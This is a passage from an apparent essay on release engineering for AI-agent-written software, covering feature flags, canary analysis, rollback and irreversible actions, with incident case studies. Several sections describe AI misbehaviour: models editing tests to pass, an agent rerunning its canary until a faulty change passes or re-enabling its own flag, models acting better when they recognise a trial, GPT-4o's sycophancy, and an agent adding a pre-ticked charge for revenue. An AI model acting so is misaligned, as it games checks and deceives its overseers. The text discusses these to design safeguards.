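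A release flag keeps new code off until somebody decides to try it, unlike a kill switch, which stops the code only after somebody notices harm. Google's report attributes the outage to the lack of error handling and of a release flag. It says that with a flag, "the issue would have been caught in staging", a test copy of the system. Google now promises to put every change to its critical programs behind a flag that is off by default.

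The claim about staging is plausible but incomplete. The crash occurred only when the new code processed a policy with blank fields. If nobody had tried such a policy in staging, Google could have turned the flag on everywhere without trouble and had the same crash later. A flag lets engineers test new code on a small scale, but they still have to run the case that breaks it. Knight's staged installation had the same weakness, since no live order used the flag until 1 August.

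### What a flag needs in order to work

Someone has to build the flag before it is needed, because adding one during an outage means deploying new code to a system that is already failing. Google had built its switch in advance, and its engineers still needed about 15 minutes to get it ready after they knew the cause.

The flag also has to cover the part that can do harm. *Feature Flag*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, advises developers to put flags only on the entry points that lead users to a new feature. This keeps the checks few and easy to remove, but it doesn't cover code that runs without a user, such as a nightly job. At the shop, a flag on the refund page would not stop a nightly program from sending wrong refunds.

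A flag's off position also has to work. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, reports that it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes on 5 December 2025. Its engineers had used a kill switch to disable a rule. They had used the switch in earlier incidents, but never on a rule of that type. The software skipped the rule correctly, then failed when it looked for the result that the rule would have produced. According to Cloudflare, the error had gone unnoticed for many years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, because every system eventually behaves unexpectedly and operators need ways to change it while it runs.

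Testing each flag both on and off would catch many such errors. Hodgson points out that most flags do not affect one another, so a team with ten flags does not need to test all 1,024 combinations. He recommends testing the settings the team expects to use in production, and the same settings with the new features off. This works only if "off" means the old behaviour for every flag.

Lastly, someone has to know that the flag exists and what it does. Knight's developers knew about their flag but didn't know that the code behind it had lost its counter. Hodgson suggests giving each flag a plain description, since an engineer may not remember during an outage what "basic-rec-algo" turns on.

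### Features that agents write

An agent can easily meet the first condition by adding a flag to every feature it writes, along with tests for the flag on and off, work that people can find tedious. A person still decides when to release the feature, and can try it on the live site before customers see it. Trying a feature is easier than reading its code, so a product manager or an engineer can do it. But it reveals little about hidden faults such as security holes, so it does not replace code review.

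Making sure that the flag covers the risky path is harder. An agent that writes a new refund formula may also tidy up a shared function that calculates discounts. If the flag guards only the new formula, turning it off leaves the changes to the discount function in place. The shop can check for this by running its old tests, unedited, with the flag off. They should all pass, because customers should see the same behavior as before. Reviewers can also focus on the lines outside the flag, since those take effect as soon as the code is deployed.

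Deployed but unreleased features also pile up. If agents finish 40 features in a month and the product manager releases 10, the other 30 stay in production behind flags while developers and agents change the code around them. A feature that worked when the agent finished it may no longer work when someone turns it on.

### Agents that act directly

A flag works only when the software that contains it runs. An agent that deletes a database table through a cloud provider's interface doesn't run the shop's code, so no flag in that code can stop it. The same is true of an agent that shuts down servers or edits customer records directly.

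A team can let an operator halt an agent partway through a task by sending the agent's commands through a program that checks a flag before passing each one on. This works only if the agent has no other route to the provider. The switch stops later commands but doesn't restore anything the agent has already deleted.

A feature flag also depends on someone noticing the problem in time. An agent that issues a command every five seconds would issue 480 in the 40 minutes that Google needed. The SEC criticised Knight for a similar gap. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the monitoring screen had no connection to the router, and no limit stopped the orders automatically. For an agent, such a limit could be a program that automatically turns the flag off after, say, 20 deletions in an hour.

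A feature flag does not limit an agent that can turn it back on. Hodgson prefers to keep flag settings in version control with the code, so that changes to them are tested and recorded in the same way. This puts the settings among the files the agent edits every day. The team can require a person to approve any edit to the settings files, or move the settings to a separate service that the agent cannot log in to. It also has to protect the line of code that checks the flag, because an agent can get the same result by deleting that line. Telling the agent to leave the flag alone is weak protection, because models have edited tests to get a pass even when instructed not to.

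### An agent that writes a feature and releases it

Suppose the shop tells an agent to increase revenue per order and lets it control its own flags. The agent adds a $3 gift-wrapping option to the checkout, with the box already ticked, and turns on its flag for 1% of customers. Of these, 40% leave the box ticked, so revenue rises by $1.20 per order. No errors appear, and the agent turns the flag on for everyone.

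The flag has met all four conditions, and the shop can still withdraw the feature in seconds. But nobody at the shop has decided whether to charge people for something they did not ask for. Complaints and lost customers may take months to appear in any figure the agent monitors. A launch vote like Flickr's can settle this kind of question.

A hurried manager might look at the $1.20 and approve the feature too. The shop could also instruct the agent not to use ticked boxes, which would probably help more than an inattentive manager. But a rule covers only what someone thought of in advance. The case for a human decision is stronger for new kinds of features than for the twentieth small adjustment to a page.

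One fair objection is that people who approve every release may become as overloaded as code reviewers. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, creates about 2,300 flags a month. If each release decision takes ten minutes, that is about 383 hours a month, or the working time of two to three people. A large company can manage this by spreading the work across its teams, but ten times as many flags would need more than twenty people.

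A compromise is to let the agent turn features off but not on. It could then react to a failure at night, and if it made a mistake, the shop would usually only be missing a feature until morning. The flags it may turn off need to be chosen carefully, because turning off a fraud check can do more harm than the fault that prompted it. Cloudflare's outage also began when engineers turned something off.

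### How old flags accumulate

Teams add a feature flag when they need it but have little reason to remove it promptly once they no longer do. In *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, Tërnava (2026) traced every flag she could find in the histories of two large open-source projects up to August 2025.

| | Kubernetes (runs software across many servers) | GitLab (hosts and tests code) |
|---|---|---|
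| Period | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Additions above removals | 35% | 13% |
| Time until half the flags are gone | 734 days | 185 days |

The 35% figure for Kubernetes may understate how far removals lag behind additions. On three occasions its developers renamed or reordered existing flags, and the count seems to include about 210 of those flags as both additions and removals. Without them, additions would exceed removals by roughly 65%. GitLab removes a larger share of its flags but adds so many that its total still grows faster in absolute terms. Across the two projects, 33 flags meant to be temporary have already existed longer than any flag that was removed.

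Tërnava suggests that AI-assisted development may speed up this growth, though she cannot test this with her data. If teams added more features but removed old flags at the same rate, more old flags would remain.

Old flags may also make agents' work worse. An agent learns how a system works mostly by reading its code, and code behind a flag that is off looks much like code that runs. In *When Relevant Code Is Wrong*, Assunção and Periyathambi (2026) built a small example system with three regional versions and gave an ordinary search tool six programming tasks. On average, only half of the material the tool found applied to the region in question.

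Preferring recent material did not help, because one region had gone back to the older design, so everything recent was wrong for that region. A tool that checked which flags were on excluded all the misleading material, but it followed the same rules that the researchers used to score it. The researchers also did not test whether agents write worse code after reading the wrong material, so the harm is likely but unmeasured.

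### Whether agents can clean up

Removing a flag means deleting the check, the unused code path and its tests, and keeping the other path. The job is well defined and tedious, so it is a good one to give to agents. At DoorDash, removing even a simple flag involves between 3 and 20 files. In May 2026 the company had more than 56,000 flags and classed 1,659 of them as stale.

Chandratre and Datar, who work at DoorDash, built a system in which one agent looks up each stale flag's live setting and proposes which code path to keep. An engineer confirms the choice, and a second agent edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request. The first agent checks the live setting because the code alone may not show whether a feature was launched or abandoned. If DoorDash abandoned a feature, its flag is off for everyone, and an agent that assumed the feature had launched would keep its code and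 release it by accident.

Of 50 flags, the agents removed 31 correctly at the first attempt and 14 after minor revision. Engineers had to step in for the other five, where the agents had missed one or two links in a long chain of code. On average, a removal took 13.8 minutes, compared with the company's estimate of one to two hours by hand, and cost $4.79. At that price, clearing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000. The researchers saw no bugs from the removals, but the study covered only one company and one programming language, and 50 removals are too few to rule out a fault rate of a few per cent.

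DoorDash's engineers now want to let the system approve simple flag removals without an engineer. This would save time, but once a flag is removed, the team can't turn the feature off without a new deployment. DoorDash treats a flag as stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days, the code still mentions it, and it is neither retired nor on a list of exceptions. A kill switch that nobody has used in that time would meet these criteria unless someone had put it on the list. The system could therefore remove a switch that operators need during an outage.

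Old code can remain on a server even after the pull request that deletes it is merged. Knight's developers had written an update that deleted the old code, but it reached only seven of eight servers. Before a team considers a flag removed, it should confirm that every server runs the new version, and it should give the next flag a new name.

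## Canary releases, for code and for the agent itself

A feature flag lets a team show new code to 1% of its customers, but someone still has to judge how the trial went. In a canary release, a program can make that judgement. Davidovič and Beyer explain in *Canary Analysis Service* (2018) that the name refers to the caged birds that once warned miners of dangerous gases.

A canary release relies on harm showing up early and in a small sample. Agents make this less likely because many more changes are being tested at once. It is even less likely when the agent itself is being tested, because a new version's faults may take weeks to appear.

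### How Kayenta judges a change

In 2018 Google and Netflix released Kayenta, a free program for canary analysis that grew out of Netflix's internal system, as Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta*. Almost everyone at Netflix who deployed with Spinnaker, the company's deployment tool, already used canary analysis, and most deployments at Google got it by default, according to LaunchDarkly's transcript of a talk by Kayenta's developers, *Performing automated canary analysis across a diverse set of cloud platforms*.

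A trial with Kayenta goes as follows:

1. The team starts two small groups of servers. The canary group runs the new version and the baseline group runs the old one.
2. Kayenta collects the same measurements from both groups, such as error rates, response times and processor load. It can discard extreme readings.
3. It compares the groups on each measurement with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the readings from both groups together and checks whether one group's readings are higher than chance would explain. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* lists the main results as "High", "Low" and "Pass", where a pass means no significant difference.
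4. It calculates a score, which is the percentage of measurements that pass. If nine out of ten pass, the score is 90, as Spinnaker explains.
5. It compares the score with two thresholds. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a three-hour trial and an hourly check, with 95 counting as a success and anything below 75 as unhealthy.

The main servers would make a poor comparison because they may have been running for weeks. Their caches are full and their memory use has had time to grow, so they differ from new servers for reasons unrelated to the change. Slides from QCon New York (2015) show that Netflix already used a separate control group, in a service with 88 ordinary servers, six control servers and six canaries. Running the control servers and canaries at the same time also matters. IMVU's script compared servers with their own figures from a minute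 earlier, so a sudden rush of visitors could have looked like a fault.

The score can hide a serious problem in a single measurement. With 20 measurements, a change that worsens only one still scores 95 and succeeds. The online shop would want a change in its average refund to stop the canary regardless of the other 19 measurements, so it has to set that rule in advance.

### How many requests a canary needs

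A canary can miss real harm simply because too few requests pass through it. To compare two error rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly this many requests:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions do not differ, counting both apparent improvements and harm. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a site receives 1,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them, or ten a second, to the canary group, and that the old version fails on 0.1% of requests.

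| Error rate of the new version | Requests needed per group | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 5 minutes |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 0.15% | 78,000 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 0.11% | 1.6 million | 46 hours |

A rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.11% is a tenth as large as a rise to 0.2%, but detecting it takes about 70 times as many requests. The smaller rise still matters, because it would add 8,640 failed requests a day once every server ran the new version. A six-hour canary on this site can reliably detect only faults that raise the error rate to about 0.13% or more.

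Canary releases are harder for smaller companies because they have less traffic. At a site with ten requests a second, a 1% canary would need 65 hours to detect a doubling of errors. Splitting the traffic evenly between the old and new versions would cut this to 78 minutes but expose half the customers to the fault.

Kayenta compares readings taken over time instead of counting individual requests, so the table is only a guide to how much data it needs. But it too needs a lot of data to detect small differences.

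### A thousand changes a day

If agents raise the number of changes to 1,000 a day and each change gets a six-hour canary, then by Little's law an average of 250 canaries will be running at once.

Whether this causes trouble depends on where the changes are. If they are spread evenly over 100 separate services, each service has two or three canaries at a time. A fault in one service may harm another, but it usually harms the second service's canary and baseline groups equally, so comparing them still works.

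If all 250 canaries are in one program, each gets too little traffic. Suppose the site with 1,000 requests a second sets aside a tenth of its traffic for trials. Each of the 250 canary groups and 250 baseline groups would receive one request every five seconds and need almost 33 hours to detect a doubling of errors. Sharing one baseline group would reduce this to about 16 hours, still much longer than the trial.

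The team could instead put many changes into each canary, but then any of them could have caused a failure, as in big releases. A better way is to put every change behind its own flag and turn each flag on for its own randomly chosen group of users, where groups can overlap. One user might then have changes 3, 41 and 200, while another has 41 and 77. Because the combinations are random, a statistical analysis can estimate the effect of each change from the same traffic. The estimates become unreliable when changes affect one another.

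Chance also causes false alarms. A two-sided 5% test finds a difference in 5% of harmless changes, and about half of these look like harm. If nearly all of the 1,000 daily changes are harmless, the team would stop about 25 of them unnecessarily each day, even with only one measurement. With ten independent measurements, any of which could stop a change, it would stop over 200. Combining measurements into a score, as Kayenta does, avoids many of these stops but sometimes misses harm that affects only one measurement.

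Suppose that 2% of the changes are faulty and that each faulty change doubles the error rate. The canaries stop 16 of the 20 faulty changes, along with about 25 harmless ones. Engineers who find that most alarms are false will be tempted to rerun a stopped change and accept a pass. A faulty change has a 20% chance of passing one trial but a 36% chance of passing at least one of two. An agent that can restart its own canary could keep trying, unnoticed, until a faulty change passed. The pipeline should therefore count the attempts.

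A stricter test that cuts false stops from 25 a day to about one needs roughly 46,000 requests in each group to detect a doubling of errors, about twice as many as before. A large site has enough traffic for this when a change is important, but probably not for 250 changes at once in the same program.

### Data that bypasses the canary

A canary protects only against changes that go through it. Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019, on 18 November 2025, began with a change to database permissions that the company was making gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a program queried the database to build a file that helps Cloudflare distinguish automated visitors from people. The new permissions made the query return duplicate rows, so the file grew far beyond its usual 60 or so entries. When it exceeded 200 entries, the limit in Cloudflare's traffic-handling software, the newer version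 of that software crashed.

The database was working properly, so watching it more closely during the gradual change would not have helped. The harm appeared on the machines that read the file, and Cloudflare sent each new file to its whole network at once.

The gradual database change even made the fault harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which made the engineers suspect an attack. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors, but the engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

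Cloudflare distributes this file quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly, so a six-hour canary would defeat the purpose. A one-minute trial on a few servers would have added little delay, and it would probably have exposed the bad file, which caused errors as soon as the software tried to use it.

Netflix built something similar after a manual error corrupted the data about its films and shows. According to thenote.app's *The Data Canary*, its code canaries missed the fault because no code had changed. Netflix now tests new versions of this data on real viewers' requests, using permanent canary and baseline groups. Amados (2026) reports that the system detects problems in under ten minutes.

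Netflix has also found a way to expose faults sooner. In an ordinary canary release, an app whose request fails may retry and reach a server running the old version, which hides the fault. A talk published by InfoQ describes how Netflix keeps each user in the same group for the whole trial, usually 45 minutes to an hour, so retries also reach the new version and fail. This gives viewers in the canary group a worse experience if the new version is faulty.

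Agents often change data, permissions and configuration directly. A company that has canaries only for code will miss these changes, so it should also release the files and settings its agents produce in stages to the programs that use them.

### A fault that waited for the right load

Microsoft's email service failed for nearly a day on 12 and 13 November 2026. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributes the failure to a latent Windows defect on the gateway servers that connect users to the service.

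The defect came from an update in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under heavy load, however, it made processor cores wait for one another to use the same internal resource. The waiting was worse on servers with more cores, and Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores.

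The defect surfaced when part of the gateway's capacity was out of service, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the total, to an unrelated fault, but its final report attributed it to planned maintenance. The Teams traffic had moved about 15 hours before the outage, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

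When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to healthy servers, which then failed in the same way. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on Thursday to 16:10 on Friday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

A canary in July would probably have missed this defect at any sample size, because the conditions that triggered it were absent. Even if a few canary servers had failed, the others could easily have taken over their traffic. The chain of failures became possible only when every server had the same defect.

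A team can look for such faults by sending a few servers more traffic than usual. If 14% of capacity disappears, each remaining server has to carry about 16% more, even if demand doesn't rise. Running the traffic test on the most powerful machines as well as the weakest might have exposed Microsoft's defect, but it would not show how failures spread from one server to the next.

The age of the change also made the outage harder to end. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, wrote that the company's usual tools for rollbacks, staged releases and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour.

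Neither Cloudflare nor Microsoft attributed its outage to an AI agent. AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the other failures that week, which affected the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, among others. Deutscher reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said authorities believed the disruptions occurred because companies were patching vulnerabilities on a much larger scale. AI models have found thousands of these vulnerabilities. An urgent security patch leaves little time for a canary release, and a shorter trial includes fewer requests and fewer kinds of load.

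### When the agent is the thing released

Cloudflare and Microsoft each released a change to a system. A company can also release a new version of the agent that makes such changes, with a new model, an extra line in its standing instructions, or a different setting for how long it thinks. Any of these affects everything the agent does afterwards.

Suppose an agent makes 500 changes a day and 2% of them are faulty. If a new model raises the fault rate to 3%, the company has 15 faulty changes a day instead of 10. They are scattered across different systems, and each looks like an ordinary mistake. Canaries on the individual changes may stop some of them, but nobody can tell from one stopped change that the agent has become worse.

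To find out, the team has to treat each of the agent's changes as one observation. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 changes per version. Collecting them takes 15 days if the team splits the work evenly between the two models, but more than two years if the new model gets 1% of the work, as in a cautious canary. A much larger rise, such as from 2% to 10%, can be detected far sooner, with about 140 changes per version.

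The agent's supplier has far more traffic to compare, but it may never learn which of its customers' changes later failed. It can also release an update without customers knowing they are testing it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for about six weeks in spring 2026 that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the underlying models.

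| Change | In effect | Problem | Result of earlier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default thinking effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The agent kept discarding its reasoning and became forgetful | Passed code reviews and automated tests |
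| Told the agent to write less | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell | No decline in several weeks of testing |

The lower effort setting worked as Anthropic intended. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic judged that faster answers were worth a small loss of intelligence. A canary that measured response times would have shown an improvement. Most users kept the new default, which might also have looked like approval, but Anthropic reversed the decision after enough users complained.

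The second change contained a bug. Anthropic meant to discard a session's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, to make the session cheaper to resume, but the program kept discarding reasoning on every later turn. The agent continued to work while gradually losing the record of why it had made its earlier edits. A 45-minute canary on new sessions could not have triggered the bug, because no session would have been idle for an hour. A six-hour trial would have triggered it in some sessions, but error counts might well have stayed normal because the agent still responded.

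Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One was running only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. This is the problem of overlapping canaries, with two experiments instead of 250. Afterwards, Anthropic tried its AI code reviewer on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

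The third change limited the agent to 25 words between actions and, normally, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations only after the complaints. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

A small decline is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks in an evaluation and a new instruction lowers this to 77%. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 2,900 attempts per version, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. A 200-task evaluation could easily show no decline, or even an improvement.

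The complaints seemed inconsistent because the changes affected different users at different times. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms depended on when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

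Anthropic promised to test every change to the instructions on a broad set of evaluations for each model. It also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods for changes that might reduce intelligence. During a soak period, a change stays in limited use for a set time before wider release. These steps should make it easier to trace a decline to its cause. They would not have settled the choice between speed and intelligence, because Anthropic needed to know which its users preferred.

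Anthropic says users' feedback and reproducible examples helped it find the faults. Companies that run agents unattended lose some of this protection. Someone who works with an agent all day may notice that it has become forgetful, but in an automated pipeline the only sign may be a slightly worse pull request.

### A model that did well in its trial

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

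OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the launch, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could confirm their impression. It launched the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' doubts.

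The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The trial measured how much users liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a bigger trial would only have made OpenAI surer of the wrong conclusion. The training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

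*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation of the sycophancy, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A coding agent could mislead its reviewers in a similar way. If a new version describes its pull requests more confidently, reviewers may approve more of them even though the code is no better. A canary that treats the approval rate as a measure of quality would then favour the more persuasive agent.

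OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch because of testers' judgements even when the numbers look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. These steps give human judgement a formal role again, as in Flickr's launch votes, but blocking a launch depends on managers being willing to delay a popular update because a few experts are uneasy.

### Harm that takes longer than the trial

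Even with the right measurement, six hours may be too short. An agent might copy the same calculation into four files instead of sharing it, which causes no trouble until someone changes it in only three of them. It might leave a security hole that nobody discovers for a year. Neither fault raises the error rate on the day of deployment.

Suppose it takes an average of 30 days to discover a fault in an agent's work, with the same chance of discovery each day. A six-hour canary would reveal fewer than one in a hundred of these faults. The study of merged agent pull requests by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues allowed 30 days for repairs to appear, which would still miss more than a third of the faults in this example.

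The two groups in a trial of agents can also affect each other. If a new model and an old one both edit the shop's code, the old model soon has to work with the new one's output. If the new model writes confusing code, both models' results get worse and the difference between them shrinks. A team can reduce this effect by giving each model separate projects, but it then has fewer independent units to compare, since 500 changes to one project may share the same difficulties.

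To detect harms that appear slowly, the team can keep a random share of tasks on the old agent for a month or more after moving the rest to the new one. It can then compare the two agents on follow-up fixes, incidents and the time people spend on reviews. The drawbacks are that some work goes to what may be an inferior agent, and that a supplier may retire the old model before the comparison ends. The comparison may still be worthwhile for a company that relies heavily on agents, because results from the first six hours can't replace a month of them.

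### Whether a small trial predicts behaviour at scale

A canary also assumes that the new version will behave in wider use as it did in the trial. This is usually reasonable for code that runs under the same conditions. It is less certain for a model that can recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

Current models show some evidence of this. For example, peralice tentatively found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less on one task when the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. That finding does not show that models recognise canaries.

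If a model recognised when it was in a trial, the trial could make it look much safer than it is. Suppose an agent takes improper shortcuts in 30% of difficult tasks, but in only 10% when it recognises a trial, and it recognises four trials in five. The team would measure a rate of 14%, less than half the rate in ordinary work. Running more trials would make the measurement more precise but would not bring it closer to 30%.

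An agent is less likely to recognize a trial in a canary release than in a prepared test, because the tasks come from real work. The team should still keep clues out of the agent's surroundings, since it may be able to read a server name that contains "canary", an instruction that mentions an evaluation, or a log file that exists only during trials. Ideally, reviewers should not know which version did the work either, because they may check a new version more carefully.

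An agent's behaviour can also change with scale, even when it cannot detect that it is on trial. Five agents may rarely edit the same file, but 500 may do so constantly, or overload a shared database by all retrying a failed command. Increasing the agent's share of tasks from 1% to 10% and then 50%, with a pause at each stage, gives engineers a chance to find such problems before it handles every task. The agent also needs the same permissions and supervision during the trial as it will have afterwards. If an engineer approves every command for a month, good results reveal little about what the agent will do when it can run commands without approval.

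## Rollback and actions that cannot be undone

Canaries and feature flags help only if a team can withdraw a faulty change. This is usually easy with code. But agents also delete data, send messages and move money, and then the earlier state may be impossible to restore, or restoring it may depend on someone outside the company.

### Rollback and its alternatives

Suppose the online shop's faulty refund formula has been live for a day. A rollback restores the previous version of the program, so the next refund is correct. Fixing forward means deploying a correction to the new version, as Microsoft did to end its email outage. This is usually slower because someone has to write and test the correction while customers wait.

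Neither method repairs data. If a script corrupts the shop's order database at 3 p.m., the shop can replace it with a backup. If the backup is from 2 a.m. and the shop takes 40 orders an hour, the restored database will be missing 520 good orders. Many databases also keep a log of every write, and the shop can recover nearly all of those orders by replaying the log on the backup up to 2:59 p.m.

The shop can only compensate for refunds it has already paid, which means taking a new action to offset the old one. If it overpaid 5,000 customers by $2 each, it can ask for the money back, but asking would probably cost more than the $10,000 it is owed.

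### Why DevOps came to prize fast recovery

The share of time that a service works depends on the average time between failures and the average time to repair one:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

A service that fails once a quarter and takes eight hours to repair is down for 32 hours a year. One that fails every week but recovers in five minutes is down for 4 hours 20 minutes, less than a seventh as long, even though it fails 13 times as often.

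Allspaw made this argument in a 2010 blog post, *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)*, where MTTR is the mean time to repair and MTBF is the mean time between failures. The qualification "for most types of F" matters for agents because they can cause failures that cannot be repaired. If an agent deletes a database and no copy survives, the team cannot make up for the loss by recovering quickly from other failures.

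Stripe, which processes online payments, took fast recovery further than most companies. Other companies' programs send it commands through application programming interfaces (APIs). In a letter to its customers, Stripe (2023) reported deploying its core payments APIs 5,978 times in 2022, about 16 times a day. Its systems automatically rolled back the 1,100 deployments that failed its acceptance criteria, which were 18% of the total, or about three a day. The APIs' reliability that year was consistently above 99.999%.

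Reliability of 99.999% allows the equivalent of about five minutes of complete failure a year. If each of the 1,100 deployments had broken every request for one second, the total would have been 18 minutes, so most of them must have reached very little traffic or done very little harm. The next year's letter supports the first explanation. According to eFinancialCareers' *Stripe's meticulous coding process and the Collisons' peculiar peanut analogy*, Stripe first tries a change on a single production machine, called a canary, and automatically redirects traffic to the stable version if the readings look abnormal.

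As paddo points out, Stripe never said how many of the 1,100 were false alarms. A high false-alarm rate would not matter much, because a needless rollback only delays a good change. Stripe has since grown busier without becoming less reliable. A speaker in Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* said its critical APIs were available 99.9996% of the time in the previous year, when its staff merged well over a thousand production pull requests a day.

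Stripe's automatic rollbacks restore the code that handles payments. They do not bring back a payment that the code has already sent.

### From code to money

| What changed | How to reverse it | What can prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Put the previous version back | The new version has written data that the old one can't read |
| Configuration | Restore the previous settings | Nobody recorded them |
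| Database structure | Return to the old form | Someone has deleted the old form |
| Deleted data | Cancel the deletion or restore a backup | The deletion was immediate and included the backups |
| Messages sent | Send a correction | People have already acted on the message |
| Money moved | Arrange a refund or return | The recipient refuses, has spent it, or can't be found |

Hosting companies have made changes in the first row very easy to undo. Cloudflare's *Worker version rollback limit increased from 10 to 100* (2025) announced in September that developers using its Workers service could restore any of their 100 most recent versions. At 50 deployments a day, ten versions cover less than five hours and 100 cover two days, so the longer history is more useful when agents deploy often. Configuration can be nearly as easy to roll back if it is deployed the same way as code. According to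 Graphite's *how amazon deploys code*, Amazon sends settings and feature flags through their own pipelines, which can detect a bad change and roll it back.

Even code cannot always be rolled back. A company cannot roll back a mobile app that people have already installed, as paddo notes, and correcting a web page does not correct the copies stored on other servers.

Payments are hard to roll back because reversals are separate processes with their own rules, and the sender doesn't control all of them. Stripe (2026) describes a payment as passing through four states: initiated, pending, settled and finalised. An American bank transfer can still be returned after the money seems to have arrived, and a customer can dispute a card charge long afterwards.

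It is therefore better to prevent mistaken payments, especially duplicates. ResumeGeni's *DevOps / SRE Engineer Hub*, a career guide, explains that every Stripe command that changes something accepts an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. If a program sends a payment, gets no response and retries with the same key, Stripe processes the payment only once. An agent that creates a new key for each attempt loses this protection, so the surrounding software should assign the keys.

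The table is only a rough guide, because whether an action can be undone depends on the system. If the shop's mail program holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, someone can cancel a wrong one during that time. If a database marks rows as deleted but keeps them, deletion is as easy to reverse as a configuration change.

### Making a database change reversible

Changes to the database's structure were hard to undo at IMVU. Teams have since learned to make most such changes reversible by adding the new form, running both forms side by side, and removing the old one last.

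Suppose the shop stores prices in dollars, in a column called `price`, and wants to switch to whole cents. The quick way is to run a single command that converts the column in place, so 24 becomes 2400. Any server still running the old code then charges $2,400 for a $24 order. If the new code has a fault and the team rolls it back, every server will overcharge by the same factor.

The safer way takes longer:

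1. Add an empty column called `price_cents`. The existing code ignores it.
2. Deploy code that writes each new price to both columns but still reads `price`.
3. Fill in `price_cents` for the old orders, in batches small enough not to slow the site.
4. Read both columns on live orders, and investigate any order where they disagree.
5. Use a feature flag to switch the shop to `price_cents`, while still writing to both columns.
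6. After a few weeks without trouble, stop writing to `price`, and later delete it.

If the team filled in the old orders before it began writing to both columns, any order placed in between would have no price in cents. As long as the code still writes to `price`, that column is complete, and the team can go back without losing an order. Once the code stops writing to it, the column goes out of date, and the team would have to copy the newer prices into it before going back. After the column is deleted, the team can recover its data only from a backup.

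According to ResumeGeni, Stripe calls the steps in this sequence dual-write, backfill, dual-read, cutover and cleanup. A small shop could avoid most of them by closing for a night, but Stripe can't because its database service answers more than five million queries a second, as it explains in an article on moving live data.

Agents are well suited to this work because it is tedious and easy to describe. Unless told otherwise, they may still choose the quick way, because the single command passes its tests on a test database with one server and a few rows. A pipeline can prevent this by rejecting any pull request that both stops using a column and deletes it. The deletion then becomes a separate task, which a person can approve after the waiting period. This also protects the feature flag in step 5, which would not work if turning it off made the program use a deleted column.

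### PocketOS

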